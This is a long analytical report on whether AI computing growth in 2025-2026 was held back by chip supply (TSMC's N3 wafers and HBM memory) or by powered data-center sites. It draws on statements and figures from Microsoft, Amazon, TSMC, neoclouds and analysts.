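The cost of leaving accelerators idle gives some idea of how long Microsoft would have let them wait. An unused accelerator loses value almost as fast as one in use, because newer chips make both obsolete. The loss on 10,000 accelerators can be estimated from the 2023 H100 price, assuming that they lose their value evenly over five years:

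- Purchase price: 10,000 × $30,700 = $307 million
- Useful life: 5 × 365 = 1,825 days
- Loss per day: $307 million ÷ 1,825 = about $168,000

A month's delay therefore costs about $5 million, or 1.7 percent of the purchase price. Six months cost 10 percent and a year costs 20 percent. These figures depend heavily on how long the equipment is assumed to last. Microsoft's annual report gives a range of two to six years for servers and network equipment, which would put the daily loss at $420,000 for a two-year life and $140,000 for a six-year life. If the $307 million tied up in the purchase costs the buyer 8 percent a year, that adds $67,000 a day.

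Assuming that chips lose value at a steady rate probably understates the cost of delay for a company short of powered sites. By Epoch AI's trend for computation per watt, a chip installed after a year in a warehouse uses power that would let a newer chip do about 26 percent more work. Delay can also hold up revenue already under contract. Hood said in January that customers had already committed to many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying, for most of the chips' useful life.

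Buyers still have a good reason to order chips early. Nobody knows exactly when a building will be ready, and if the chips come late, a scarce powered site stands empty while customers wait. Suppose a day with an empty building costs twice as much as a day with chips waiting. Moving delivery forward by a day adds a day of waiting if the chips arrive before the building is ready, and saves an empty day if they arrive after. The expected cost is lowest when these two effects balance, which happens when the chips have a two-in-three chance of arriving before the building is ready.

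On these assumptions, a well-run company will often have accelerators waiting for a building, and more often as powered sites become scarcer. A wait of a few weeks costs 1 or 2 percent of the accelerators' price, which is worth paying to avoid having a powered site with no chips to put in it. After several months, postponing the next order usually makes more sense, unless the buyer would lose its place in Nvidia's queue.

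Hyperscalers seem to follow roughly this approach. They usually buy servers and network equipment only months before a data center opens, because they don't want to hoard chips that they can't power and that may become outdated, according to 卜's *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, a Chinese summary of a 2026 column by Bloomberg's Chris Bryant. It also relays BloombergNEF's suggestion that companies put new chips into existing data centers in place of older ones. This gets the new chips running without a new site, but it means retiring working equipment early.

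Some equipment would be waiting even if every building opened on time, because workers have to unpack, connect and test it. The amount is easy to estimate:

equipment waiting = value arriving per week × weeks from dock to live

Epoch AI's figures imply that Microsoft's stock of computing and network equipment grew by about $1.5 billion a week in the second half of 2025. Assuming new equipment took four weeks to bring into service, about $6 billion of it would have been waiting at any time. That total includes ordinary servers as well as accelerators. Even so, a company of Microsoft's size could have had tens of thousands of accelerators not yet in service in October 2025 without any shortage of power or buildings.

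### Servers at Amazon and empty buildings in Santa Clara

A year after Nadella's remark, Amazon reportedly had $5 billion of Nvidia AI servers sitting idle. Sunil (2026), in *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*, blames electricity shortages at data centers. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) treats the story as an allegation and attributes the idle chips to both a lack of electricity and sites that were not ready for the equipment. The lack of electricity could be a shortage of generation or of grid connections, while the unready sites are a shortage of powered sites.

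Amazon was allegedly receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month. If "billions" means at least $2 billion, the $5 billion of servers in the warehouses amounted to no more than two and a half months of deliveries. Over a five-year life, those servers would lose about $2.7 million of value a day, or about 4 percent of their price in two and a half months. If the reports are right, Amazon's servers were probably waiting longer than normal handling requires, but the $5 billion alone does not show that the company had bought chips it could not use for years.

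The two Santa Clara data centers that Fortune described were empty buildings waiting for electricity, probably because of a shortage of grid connection. Microsoft writes off buildings over as long as 15 years, so a dollar spent on a building loses value more slowly than a dollar spent on servers. But the owner can't move a building to a place with spare power, as it could with idle chips.

According to 卜, problems with a gas pipeline permit delayed Oracle's Jupiter project in New Mexico, and Oracle issued a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events outside its control had prevented it from meeting its obligations. The pipeline was presumably meant to fuel power plants for the site, which would make this a shortage of generation. Oracle could defer its rent but still owed some payments to the project's lenders, so the delay was expensive even if no accelerators were waiting for the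 site.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of undeployed AI chips across the industry. The closest figure in the Bloomberg column is the nearly $350 billion of assets that AI companies owned but had not yet put into service. Such totals normally include half-finished buildings and the equipment going into them, so they grow in any construction boom, even if no chips are waiting for power. The servers reported at Amazon would account for less than 2 percent of the $350 billion.

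Morgan Stanley's analysts, whom the column also cites, believed that manufacturers were already making more chips than there were places to put them. They expected that by 2028 American data-center developers would lack about a third of the electricity needed to run the chips in the bank's sales forecast. That estimate depends on how many chips are sold and how many sites open over the next two years, and chipmakers may not be able to produce as many chips as the bank expects. It forecasts how many chips could end up without power and does not measure how many were idle when Nadella spoke.

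## Did chips become the main limit again in 2026?

On January 15, 2026, eleven weeks after Nadella said Microsoft was short of buildings, not chips, a Citigroup analyst asked C.C. Wei whether data centers would have enough electricity for all the chips TSMC planned to make. Wei had already asked one of the cloud companies that use TSMC's chips the same question. The company replied that it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It told Wei that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and asked him to ignore everything else until TSMC had dealt with that.

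TSMC had also looked at the supply of turbines, nuclear plants, server racks and cooling systems, and Wei reported no problems. When a Goldman Sachs analyst later asked how many gigawatts TSMC's chips could support, Wei gave no figure but said the bottleneck was still "TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption. Not yet."

Wei was repeating what a customer had told him, and a cloud company that wants more chips has good reason to assure its supplier that it can power them. Microsoft, at least, had not planned that well. Wei also had little reason to hide a shortage, because investors like to hear that customers want more than a company can make. TSMC's spending is stronger evidence than his statements. The company spent $40.9 billion on plants and equipment in 2025 and budgeted $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026, then raised that budget in July to $60 billion to $64 billion. Wei admitted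 to being "very nervous" about committing so much money.

In March, Chiam and colleagues came to the same view. They wrote that packaging and power had each held back AI since ChatGPT's release, but that the industry was now short of silicon, meaning advanced processor wafers and memory.

### Everyone moves to N3

TSMC began selling N3 wafers in 2023, at first mainly for phones and PCs, while most AI accelerators stayed on older processes. Nvidia moved to N3 in 2026 when it went from Blackwell to Rubin, and Amazon did the same with Trainium3. Google had started making N3 TPUs in 2025 and was greatly increasing their number. AMD already used N3 and kept it for parts of its next accelerator. Meta also moved its own chip to N3, in smaller volumes.

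The accelerators were only part of the new demand. Rubin's servers also use N3 for their ordinary processors and some of their network chips. TSMC also uses N3 for some of the controller dies at the bottom of HBM stacks, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In July, Wei said that AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, had revived demand for ordinary processors in AI data centers. The designers of those processors wanted the same leading-edge wafers as the accelerator designers.

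Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips will take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. The estimates come from SemiAnalysis's own models, and TSMC doesn't publish a breakdown that could confirm them. SemiAnalysis sells these models to investors and chip companies, so it gains from interest in shortages. The increase is still easy to believe because so many accelerators changed process at once, but nobody outside TSMC can justify a figure as exact as 86 percent.

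The shares can be turned into gigawatts with the figures given earlier, 1.6 million N3 wafers a year and 55,000 for each gigawatt of Rubin:

- 2026: 1.6 million × 60% ÷ 55,000 = about 17 gigawatts
- 2027: 1.6 million × 86% ÷ 55,000 = about 25 gigawatts

The 2027 figure leaves out any growth in TSMC's capacity. The 2026 figure leaves out Blackwell, which doesn't use N3 and which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin that year. Google's and Amazon's chips also need different numbers of wafers per gigawatt, so both results are rough.

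### Why TSMC could not make more

The shortage goes back to TSMC's decisions in 2023 and 2024. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that TSMC's capital spending fell in both years while the hyperscalers' spending surged. TSMC had some reason for caution, since its 5-nanometer lines were underused in 2023. Stratechery adds that nearly all of a chip factory's costs come from building and equipping it, so they don't fall if orders disappear.

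TSMC changed its mind too late to help in 2026. Wei told analysts in January that a new fab takes two to three years to build. The 2026 budget would therefore add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. The large increases would come in 2028 and 2029.

TSMC could not solve this by buying more chipmaking tools, because it had no cleanroom space for them. A cleanroom is a factory hall whose air is kept nearly free of particles. Patel says the ventilation replaces all the air every three seconds. Chiam and colleagues identified cleanroom space as the limit on N3 and expected TSMC to remain unable to meet demand for two years.

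In April TSMC announced a worldwide expansion of capacity for its N3 process, although it normally stops adding capacity to a process once output reaches the planned level and moves on to the next one. In October it added another fab, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese text of that month's earnings call.

| N3 fab | Status in October 2026 | Volume production due |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
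| Arizona, second fab | Built, installing tools | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, further fab | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | On schedule | 2028 |

None of these fabs could produce chips for sale in 2026. In the meantime, TSMC converted 5-nanometer tools to N3, shifted work between fabs and ran its production lines harder. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 to run at more than 100 percent of its rated capacity in the second half of the year.

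These measures seem to have raised N3 output a lot. N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 28 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 33 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while the company's total revenue rose from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafer revenue grew in line with the total, N3 revenue rose by about 60 percent in nine months. Higher prices probably account for some of that, but TSMC must also have shipped many more N3 wafers, and it was still short because demand grew even faster.

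### Taking wafers from phones

With no new fabs until 2027, the quickest way to make more accelerators was to shift wafers from phone chips. Chiam and colleagues estimated smartphone use of TSMC's N3 process at 437,000 wafers in 2026. If TSMC moved a quarter of those wafers to AI chips, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators, enough for roughly 2 gigawatts of data-center capacity. Moving 5 percent would yield only about 100,000 more.

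AI customers were reportedly getting clear priority because their chips are larger and more expensive and account for most of TSMC's growth. Wei denied this in April, telling analysts that TSMC did not "play favorites among our customers." AI's growing share of N3 wafers doesn't settle whether TSMC favored those customers, because phone makers were already planning to move to N2, TSMC's newer 2-nanometer family, which would free N3 wafers without any favoritism.

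On the July call, a Deutsche Bank analyst said investors were assuming that demand for 3-nanometer and newer wafers was 30 to 50 percent above supply, and asked whether the real figure was higher. Wei replied that TSMC had no number to share, but that "the gap is very big." If the investors were right, TSMC was meeting between two-thirds and three-quarters of demand for these wafers, a bigger shortfall than the one for CoWoS in 2023.

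### The memory that AI took from everyone else

Memory was also in short supply. HBM already needed about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four during 2026 as the industry moved to HBM4, the next generation.

HBM takes up a much larger share of DRAM wafers than of DRAM bits. Their figures imply that HBM accounts for about 9 percent of the DRAM bits customers wanted in 2026. If HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, those bits would take up more than a fifth of the industry's DRAM wafers. At four times the area, they would take up more than a quarter.

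Each new accelerator also needs more memory than the one before. Rubin has 50 percent more HBM than the first Blackwells. Nvidia's new server processors, which sit beside the accelerators, each have 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, up from 512 gigabytes in the previous generation. Nvidia also asked for faster HBM4 than the memory makers could easily produce, so some of their output didn't qualify.

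**The price of ordinary memory.** For several years HBM had earned better margins than ordinary memory, which gave manufacturers a reason to switch wafers to it. In 2026 that reason weakened. An example with invented prices shows why. Suppose that one wafer can yield either 300 units of ordinary memory or 100 units of HBM:

- Ordinary memory at $1 a unit brings in $300, and HBM at $4 brings in $400.
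- If the price of ordinary memory doubles to $2, the same wafer brings in $600.
- A customer has already agreed a price of $4 for the year's HBM, so that wafer still brings in $400.

The manufacturer would now earn more by making ordinary memory, even before counting the extra cost of stacking HBM. Chiam and colleagues found that margins on ordinary memory had come close to those on contracted HBM, and in some cases passed them. They expected HBM buyers to have to pay more for additional supply, mostly in negotiations over 2027 prices.

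In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company with a gross margin of 86 percent. TSMC's own margin was 67.7 percent in its best quarter of the year so far.

High prices did not quickly relieve the memory shortage, because new memory fabs, like TSMC's fabs, take years to build. Manufacturers can also get more bits from each wafer they already process by moving to a newer generation of technology. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) reports that Samsung's latest generation gives about 70 percent more bits per wafer than the one two generations earlier. But early output on a new process includes more faulty chips, and manufacturers have to stop production lines to install the new equipment. Density gains have also slowed greatly, with memory density only doubling in the past decade, compared with a rise of about a hundredfold per decade in the industry's best years.

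Memory makers have been hurt before by building too much. Demand for Windows PCs caused a memory shortage in 1993 and 1994, and companies announced about 50 new fabs over the next two years. Prices then fell by more than 60 percent. The industry had about 20 significant suppliers in the mid-1990s and now has three or four. During the pandemic, buyers ordered the same memory two or three times over to secure supply, so suppliers could not tell how much of the demand was real. Patel and colleagues note that earlier memory booms usually ended within a year or two, but they expect this one to be bigger and last longer.

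Weak sales of phones and PCs could free some memory capacity for HBM. In one of Chiam and colleagues' scenarios, a 25 percent fall in consumer shipments would free ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand. But a wafer yields only a third as many bits when it is used for HBM, so switching those wafers would meet only about 27 percent of that demand. The firm's main forecast was a fall of 10 to 15 percent, which would free enough wafers to meet 11 to 16 percent. Servers would also need some of the freed capacity.

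The memory shortage probably continued into October, when Wei again told analysts that rising component prices were hurting sales of consumer electronics. Memory therefore limits the benefit of extra N3 wafers. Chiam and colleagues rank N3 as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, with memory next, and warn that a company that gets more processors will soon have to find more HBM.

### Power plants made from ship engines

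While chips became harder to get, AI companies found more ways to obtain electricity. The best gas plants use large combined-cycle turbines, which recover waste heat to generate extra power, and only three companies make them. Waits for these turbines stretched toward the 2030s. But a data center can run on less efficient machines, and Patel's firm was tracking 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment. He described several alternatives:

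- Smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines.
- Piston engines, from about ten manufacturers, some of which have spare capacity because they are selling fewer engines for vehicles.
- Ship engines, which the cloud company Nebius was using at a data center in New Jersey that serves Microsoft.
- Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Patel thought their main supplier, Bloom Energy, could expand production quickly.

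Most of these cost more than power from the grid. Patel argued that AI companies would hardly notice, because electricity is a small part of an accelerator's total cost. He estimated the full cost of an H100, including the data center and network, at about $1.40 an hour over five years. Doubling the price of power would raise that to about $1.50.

The estimate of an extra 10 cents an hour is plausible. An H100 accounts for about 1.45 kilowatts of a site's power, so electricity would originally have cost about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a realistic price for a large American customer. The equipment also looks affordable. Patel said on-site plants could cost as much as $3,500 per kilowatt, against $1,500 for combined-cycle turbines. The difference is $2,900 for each H100, or about 2 cents an hour if the plant lasts 15 years.

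Starting sooner can easily justify the extra cost of on-site power. Patel had seen AI companies agree to rent H100s for two or three years at up to $2.40 an hour, $1 more than their hourly cost. If on-site power adds 10 cents an hour for five years, the extra cost is $4,380 per chip, which the owner would recover in six months at a profit of $1 an hour. On-site power is therefore worthwhile if it opens a site more than six months early, assuming the owner can't make up the lost time later. If a grid connection arrives after two years and the power price drops back, the break-even point is only about ten weeks.

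Patel expected on-site generation to supply about half of the capacity added each year by the end of the decade. He also thought the existing grid could support far more data centers. Utilities keep plants in reserve for a few hours of peak demand on the hottest days, and if batteries or backup generators covered those hours, data centers could use perhaps 200 gigawatts of capacity that is normally idle. He conceded the regulation would be difficult.

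These are mostly forecasts. The hundreds of gigawatts Patel cited were equipment orders, not working power plants. He expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of IT capacity in 2026, which needs around 25 gigawatts of power once cooling and other losses are included. That is well over twice the most the American grid has ever connected in a year, by BloombergNEF's estimate. Patel's figure was too high unless on-site plants made up most of the difference or the grid connected far more than before.

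### Projects that were still late

Patel himself reported delays. He said cloud companies had already sold all the Blackwell capacity due to open in early 2026, and some were falling short of what they had promised because their data centers were late. He named Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so experienced builders were affected too.

Dylan Patel also called labor a "humongous constraint." The 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 people working on it, according to his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel. At that rate, building 20 gigawatts at once would take about 83,000 workers, many of them electricians and plumbers whose skills other industries want. Dylan Patel expected electricians' wages to double or triple again. Builders were trying to reduce the number of electricians they needed by having factories assemble whole rows of servers, with the cooling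 and wiring already attached.

Electricity mattered more directly in the cases described earlier: the empty buildings in Santa Clara, Oracle's Jupiter project and, reportedly, Amazon's idle servers. More N3 wafers would not have helped these projects in the short run.

Even Wei's account had changed by June, when he said at a news conference after TSMC's annual meeting, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In its headline on the same event, DIGITIMES named both electricity and chip capacity as AI's main bottlenecks. If the headline summarized his remarks fairly, Wei no longer held his January view that power was the lesser problem.

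Rental prices offer evidence that doesn't depend on executives' statements. Chiam and colleagues found that rental prices for H100s and similar chips were rising in early 2026, even though these chips were nearly two generations old. High rents alone could mean a shortage of either chips or sites, because a customer who rents an H100 gets both. But an owner who was short only of power would want to replace old chips. On Epoch AI's trend, a 2026 chip does about twice as much computation per watt as one from 2023, so new chips would roughly double the output of the same site. Long new contracts for H100s make more sense if newer chips are hard to get.

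Some owners may have kept their H100s because their buildings couldn't cool newer servers, which weakens this argument. A rack of new Nvidia servers draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, compared with about 41 for a rack of four H100 servers, and many sites that can cool the H100 rack can't cool the newer one.

### TSMC inspects the data centers

TSMC had good reason to check whether its customers could use the chips they ordered. If they were stockpiling, orders would eventually collapse and leave it with empty fabs. Wei told analysts in July that each customer was truthful about its own needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth." Every cloud company planned to win business that some of them would lose to competitors. TSMC therefore reduced its customers' forecasts to what it thought was realistic, and checked the progress of buildings and racks so that its chips would not end up in inventory.

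By October TSMC was sending its own teams to the United States to inspect data-center construction and power supplies. In 张's text of the call, Wei said that results so far were good and that the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC told analysts that demand still exceeded supply after accounting for customers' power, construction and finances, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report on the call. In a DIGITIMES story on November 23, a senior TSMC executive still described Taiwan's chip industry as strong despite recent doubts about AI. According to the story's headline, advanced capacity remained short.

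These inspections are better evidence than the customer's assurance that Wei repeated in January, but TSMC has not published what its teams found or how many sites they visited. TSMC also had more than $60 billion of spending to defend, and it was speaking on a day when Asian chip shares were falling, partly over fears about how AI companies would pay for their data centers.

The good results are consistent with Amazon's reported stockpile. A wafer that TSMC starts in October takes months to process, package and test before anyone can install the chips. TSMC therefore needs to know which sites will be ready in 2027, and some that were behind schedule in October 2026 will have opened by then. Amazon could have too many servers in fall 2026 and still need more the following year.

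Chips were probably the main limit for the industry as a whole during most of 2026. TSMC was running N3 at full capacity, memory makers were selling everything they made at very high prices, and companies were signing new multiyear contracts for three-year-old accelerators. If more N3 wafers and HBM had been available, companies with room for more chips would have bought them, though perhaps not Amazon. More powered sites would have helped companies that had chips waiting to be installed, but other companies would have had trouble getting enough chips to fill them.

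TSMC's warning about 2027 is plausible even though two new N3 fabs should open that year. The first is due in the first half and the second in the third quarter, and a new fab needs time to reach full output. Most of the chips made from their 2027 wafers will arrive too late to run in a data center before 2028.

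## Why did companies name different bottlenecks at the same time?

In October 2026 TSMC, which could not make enough chips, warned that they would be harder to get in 2027 than in 2026. The same month, Microsoft reported capital spending of $45.2 billion for the September quarter, less than it had planned. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said spending was lower because other companies were late delivering computing capacity that Microsoft had arranged to rent (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

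### What the companies said they lacked

Cloud companies usually say that they are short of "capacity," meaning working servers in a working building. A company that lacks capacity may be missing the chips, the building or the electricity. In April 2025, Microsoft's Amy Hood expected "some AI capacity constraints beyond June," according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q3 revenue growth checks in at 33%*. In July 2026, Amazon planned to spend $220 billion over the year and still expected to fall short of demand, according to Gerut's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). Gerut attributes the shortfall to the pace at which Amazon could build data centers.

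| Date | Company | What it named | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Microsoft | Power and space | Until about June 2025 | Microsoft |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | "AI capacity" | "Beyond June" | Constellation Research |
| July 2025 | Microsoft | Capacity | Through December 2025 | Microsoft |
| October 2025 | Microsoft | "The space or the power" | At least until June 2026 | Microsoft |
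| October 2025 | Alphabet | Servers and data centers | Through 2026 | Stratechery |
| October 2025 | Meta | "Compute" | To date | Stratechery |
| Early 2026 | Nvidia | "Land, power, cooling, networking, and systems" | General statement | Nvidia's annual report |
| April 2026 | Microsoft | "GPU, CPU and storage capacity" | "At least through 2026" | Microsoft |
| July 2026 | Amazon | Capacity | 2026 | Gerut |
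| October 2026 | Microsoft | Capacity rented from other companies | September quarter | Herrera |

Stratechery uses the fall 2025 calls of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to argue that TSMC had built too few factories, which was already costing its customers revenue. The passages it quotes show that demand exceeded supply, but not that chips were the reason. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, talked about speeding up server deployment and data-center construction. On the same Microsoft call that Stratechery quotes, Hood said the company had been short of space or power, not really of chips. TSMC's cloud customer did blame silicon, but Wei reported that remark almost three months after those calls.

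The most specific evidence for Oracle and CoreWeave concerns individual projects. A gas-pipeline permit delayed Oracle's Jupiter site, and Dylan Patel named both companies among those with late data centers in early 2026.

### Relief was always a few months away

Hood's forecasts are the longest series of dated statements from any of these companies. On the July 2025 call, she recalled saying in January that supply and demand would be in better shape by June, and said she now hoped for December. In October she moved the date to at least June 2026, and in April 2026 to at least the end of that year. In 15 months, the expected end of the shortage moved back by at least 18 months.

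Hood blamed demand for the delay, telling analysts in July 2025 that it was "not because we slowed capex" and that Microsoft was trying to bring leases forward. Her account is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's report that Microsoft had frozen 1.5 gigawatts of construction, but both can be true because spending on servers can rise while building work stops.

The inputs she named also changed. In 2025 she spoke mostly of space and power, but in April 2026 she spoke of getting processors and storage into service, and said that higher component prices would add about $25 billion to the year's planned spending of $190 billion. Those higher prices are consistent with that year's shortage of memory and advanced chips.

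Microsoft's spending moved in the same direction. In the September 2025 quarter, about half of its $34.9 billion went to short-lived equipment, mainly processors and accelerators. By the June 2026 quarter the share was two-thirds of $41 billion:

- September 2025 quarter: $34.9 billion × 1/2 = about $17 billion
- June 2026 quarter: $41 billion × 2/3 = about $27 billion

Higher prices account for about $5 billion of the increase, so Microsoft was probably also buying more equipment. It would have had little reason to do that if it still had nowhere to put the chips. Microsoft also said it had opened 31 data centers and added another gigawatt of capacity in the June quarter.

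### Why Microsoft spent $5 billion less than planned

An accounting change Microsoft made in July can't explain the September 2026 shortfall. Spending for the quarter came in at $45.2 billion, and Hood's forecast of more than $50 billion already included the change. Microsoft had lengthened the assumed life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years. A long lease then covers a smaller part of a building's life, so more leases count as ordinary rent and drop out of capital spending. This cut the forecast for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion without changing what Microsoft meant to build.

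Weak demand is also an unlikely explanation. Azure's revenue grew 48 percent to $33.2 billion, above the $32.3 billion that analysts had expected (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*).

Hood herself attributed the shortfall to late capacity from outside suppliers. Some contracts for GPU computing had slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Business Insider. Microsoft also cut its capital spending forecast for calendar 2026 by another $5 billion, to $170 billion. The cut roughly matches the quarter's shortfall, which suggests Microsoft didn't expect to catch up by the end of December.

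A short delay can greatly change these figures. Microsoft records the full value of a finance lease, the kind that counts as capital spending, in the quarter when the lease begins. If a supplier hands over a leased $2 billion cluster of accelerators in early October instead of late September, the full $2 billion counts toward the December quarter instead of the September quarter.

Microsoft did not name the late suppliers. Unnamed sources told The Information that one of them was IREN, according to a Hong Kong report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*. IREN is a neocloud, a company that specializes in renting out AI accelerators, and was building a site in Childress, Texas, where Microsoft had agreed to rent servers for $9.7 billion over five years. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the shortfall came from Childress. IREN could account for all of it only if about half of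 the contract's value had been due to start in that one quarter.

IREN's results support the report of a delay. The company had $200 million of AI cloud revenue in the quarter and moved its target of more than $4 billion a year into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). That quarterly revenue equals $800 million a year, about a fifth of the target. IREN and Microsoft also revised the schedule for the Texas site, which may finish weeks or months late, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026).

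Late sites are therefore the best explanation for the shortfall, but the cause of the delays is less clear. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports that Business Insider used satellite images to trace construction delays at Microsoft's neocloud partners. Such images can show an unfinished building, but not whether its servers have arrived, so late hardware may have contributed. IREN also faced rising borrowing costs. If financing problems slowed the work at Childress, more electricity or chips would not have helped.

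Electricity was more clearly a factor in Britain. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in October that Microsoft had pulled out of a data-center project there with Nscale, another neocloud. The Hong Kong report attributes the withdrawal to a delayed grid connection. It also cites a Bloomberg story that some senior Microsoft executives regretted their neocloud deals because of delays, regulation and high costs. As with the 2025 leases, the delay may have given Microsoft a convenient way out of a deal it no longer wanted. That is less likely for the contracts that slipped into 2027, because Hood still expected to pay for them. She included the postponed capacity among the reasons spending would speed up in the first half of 2027, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*.

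### How two companies can both be right

Two companies can name opposite bottlenecks because they made different purchases years earlier. Suppose that only two companies are building:

- Company A has powered sites for 3 gigawatts and chips for 2. It brings 2 gigawatts online and complains about chips.
- Company B has chips for 3 gigawatts and powered sites for 2. It also brings 2 gigawatts online, and complains about power.

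Together, Companies A and B have 5 gigawatts of sites and 5 gigawatts of chips, but only 4 gigawatts are running. Neither sites nor chips are short overall. If Company A rented its spare site to Company B, all 5 gigawatts could run.

TSMC's cloud customer resembled Company A, since it said it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier. Microsoft resembled Company B in late 2025, after it stopped building some of its own sites. Companies trade their surpluses. Google and Meta took over leases that Microsoft had dropped, and Microsoft later rented from neoclouds. But trade can't fix every mismatch, because a spare building may be in the wrong country, lack the cooling for new servers, or be reserved for chips due in six months.

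The bottleneck can differ by location even within one company. The grid delay in Britain did not stop Microsoft from opening data centers elsewhere. An executive who sums up a worldwide business in one sentence has to choose which local problems to mention.

The speakers were also talking about different years. Hood was usually explaining the last quarter or forecasting the next few, while Wei was deciding what to build for 2028 and 2029. In July 2026 Hood told analysts that processors and accelerators had "relatively shorter lead times," and that Microsoft could slow its purchases if demand fell. That is true for a customer with a place in the queue. TSMC has to commit much earlier, because it pays for a factory years before the customer decides how many chips it wants.

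### What each speaker gains

A cloud company looks better if it blames disappointing sales on a shortage rather than on weak demand. In January 2026 an analyst told Microsoft's executives that the company's shares had fallen partly because Azure, which had grown 39 percent, was growing more slowly than investors had hoped. Hood replied that growth would have been above 40 percent if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs brought into service in the previous two quarters.

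Hood also said that Microsoft assigned its GPUs first to its own AI products, then to research and development, and gave Azure what was left. Azure's customers therefore faced a shortage partly because Microsoft chose to use scarce machines itself. Her answer shows that Microsoft was rationing working GPUs, but not whether it lacked chips or buildings, since either shortage would have forced it to ration.

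Hood kept promising relief within months and then withdrew the promise in public. An executive who only wanted an excuse for weak sales would have had little reason to do that, which makes her forecasts more believable. Her statement in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply is harder to check. Microsoft's backlog of signed commercial contracts was $678 billion in June and $677 billion in September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* and the July call, so new orders had only about replaced the work it delivered. The flat total doesn't contradict her, because the backlog is still enormous and covers office software as well as AI.

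Chipmakers want investors to believe that customers will use the chips they buy. A chip shortage suggests strong demand, but customers who are short of power may soon order less. Wei's confidence about electricity in January 2026 and Jensen Huang's dismissal of a compute glut both suited their companies. Nvidia's annual report is less reassuring because it lists land and power among the things that have to grow, though it doesn't rank them.

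Neoclouds have reason to play down delays at their own sites. IREN's shares fell 9 percent on November 5 after the report linking it to Microsoft's shortfall (Moadel, 2026, *IREN Sinks 9% After Report Links It to Microsoft's AI Spending Delay*). Nebius fell 11 percent and CoreWeave 7 percent. IREN's decision to postpone its revenue target is therefore stronger evidence than a promise that everything was on schedule. The unnamed sources are harder to judge, since people at Microsoft might prefer to blame a supplier.

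Analysts have a reason to prefer one clear bottleneck to a mixture, and to announce a change early, because they sell their explanations. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of chips and data centers, TD Cowen sent its notes on Microsoft's leases to investors who trade on such news, and Stratechery was arguing that big technology companies should support a competitor to TSMC. These incentives do not make their evidence false.

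### What would tell the two shortages apart

If powered sites are the main limit, delivered chips would probably sit unused for longer than installation takes. Buyers would start postponing chip orders and compete hard for buildings that already have electricity. If chips are the main limit, powered halls would probably stand empty while their owners wait for servers. Chip suppliers would be rationing their output, and prices for older accelerators would rise because customers can't get new ones.

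The evidence from 2024 to 2026 is uneven:

| Sign | Suggests a shortage of | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips wait for a site | Powered sites | Missing | Weak: Nadella's remark, with no count | Partial: reported at Amazon |
| Buyers postpone chip orders | Powered sites | Missing | No: Microsoft raised its GPU spending | Unclear: some rented GPU contracts slipped |
| Buyers compete for powered buildings | Powered sites | Yes: Microsoft negotiated with nearly every landlord | Yes: vacancy fell to 1.4 percent | Yes: Microsoft signed far more leases |
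| Powered halls stand empty | Chips | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Suppliers ration chips or parts | Chips | Yes: packaging and HBM | Yes: packaging | Yes: N3 wafers and memory |
| Older accelerators rise in price | Chips | Missing | Missing | Yes: H100 rents rose |

In 2024, the main limit was probably chips. TSMC and the memory makers were both rationing supply. Companies were already competing for buildings, but much of that space was for later years. Evidence of data halls that had power but no servers would strengthen the case.

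The evidence for 2025 is mixed, though by the second half of the year powered sites were the tighter limit in the main American markets. The low vacancy rate and Microsoft's complaints about buildings suggest that sites were the limit, but TSMC was still short of packaging capacity and Microsoft kept increasing its GPU orders.

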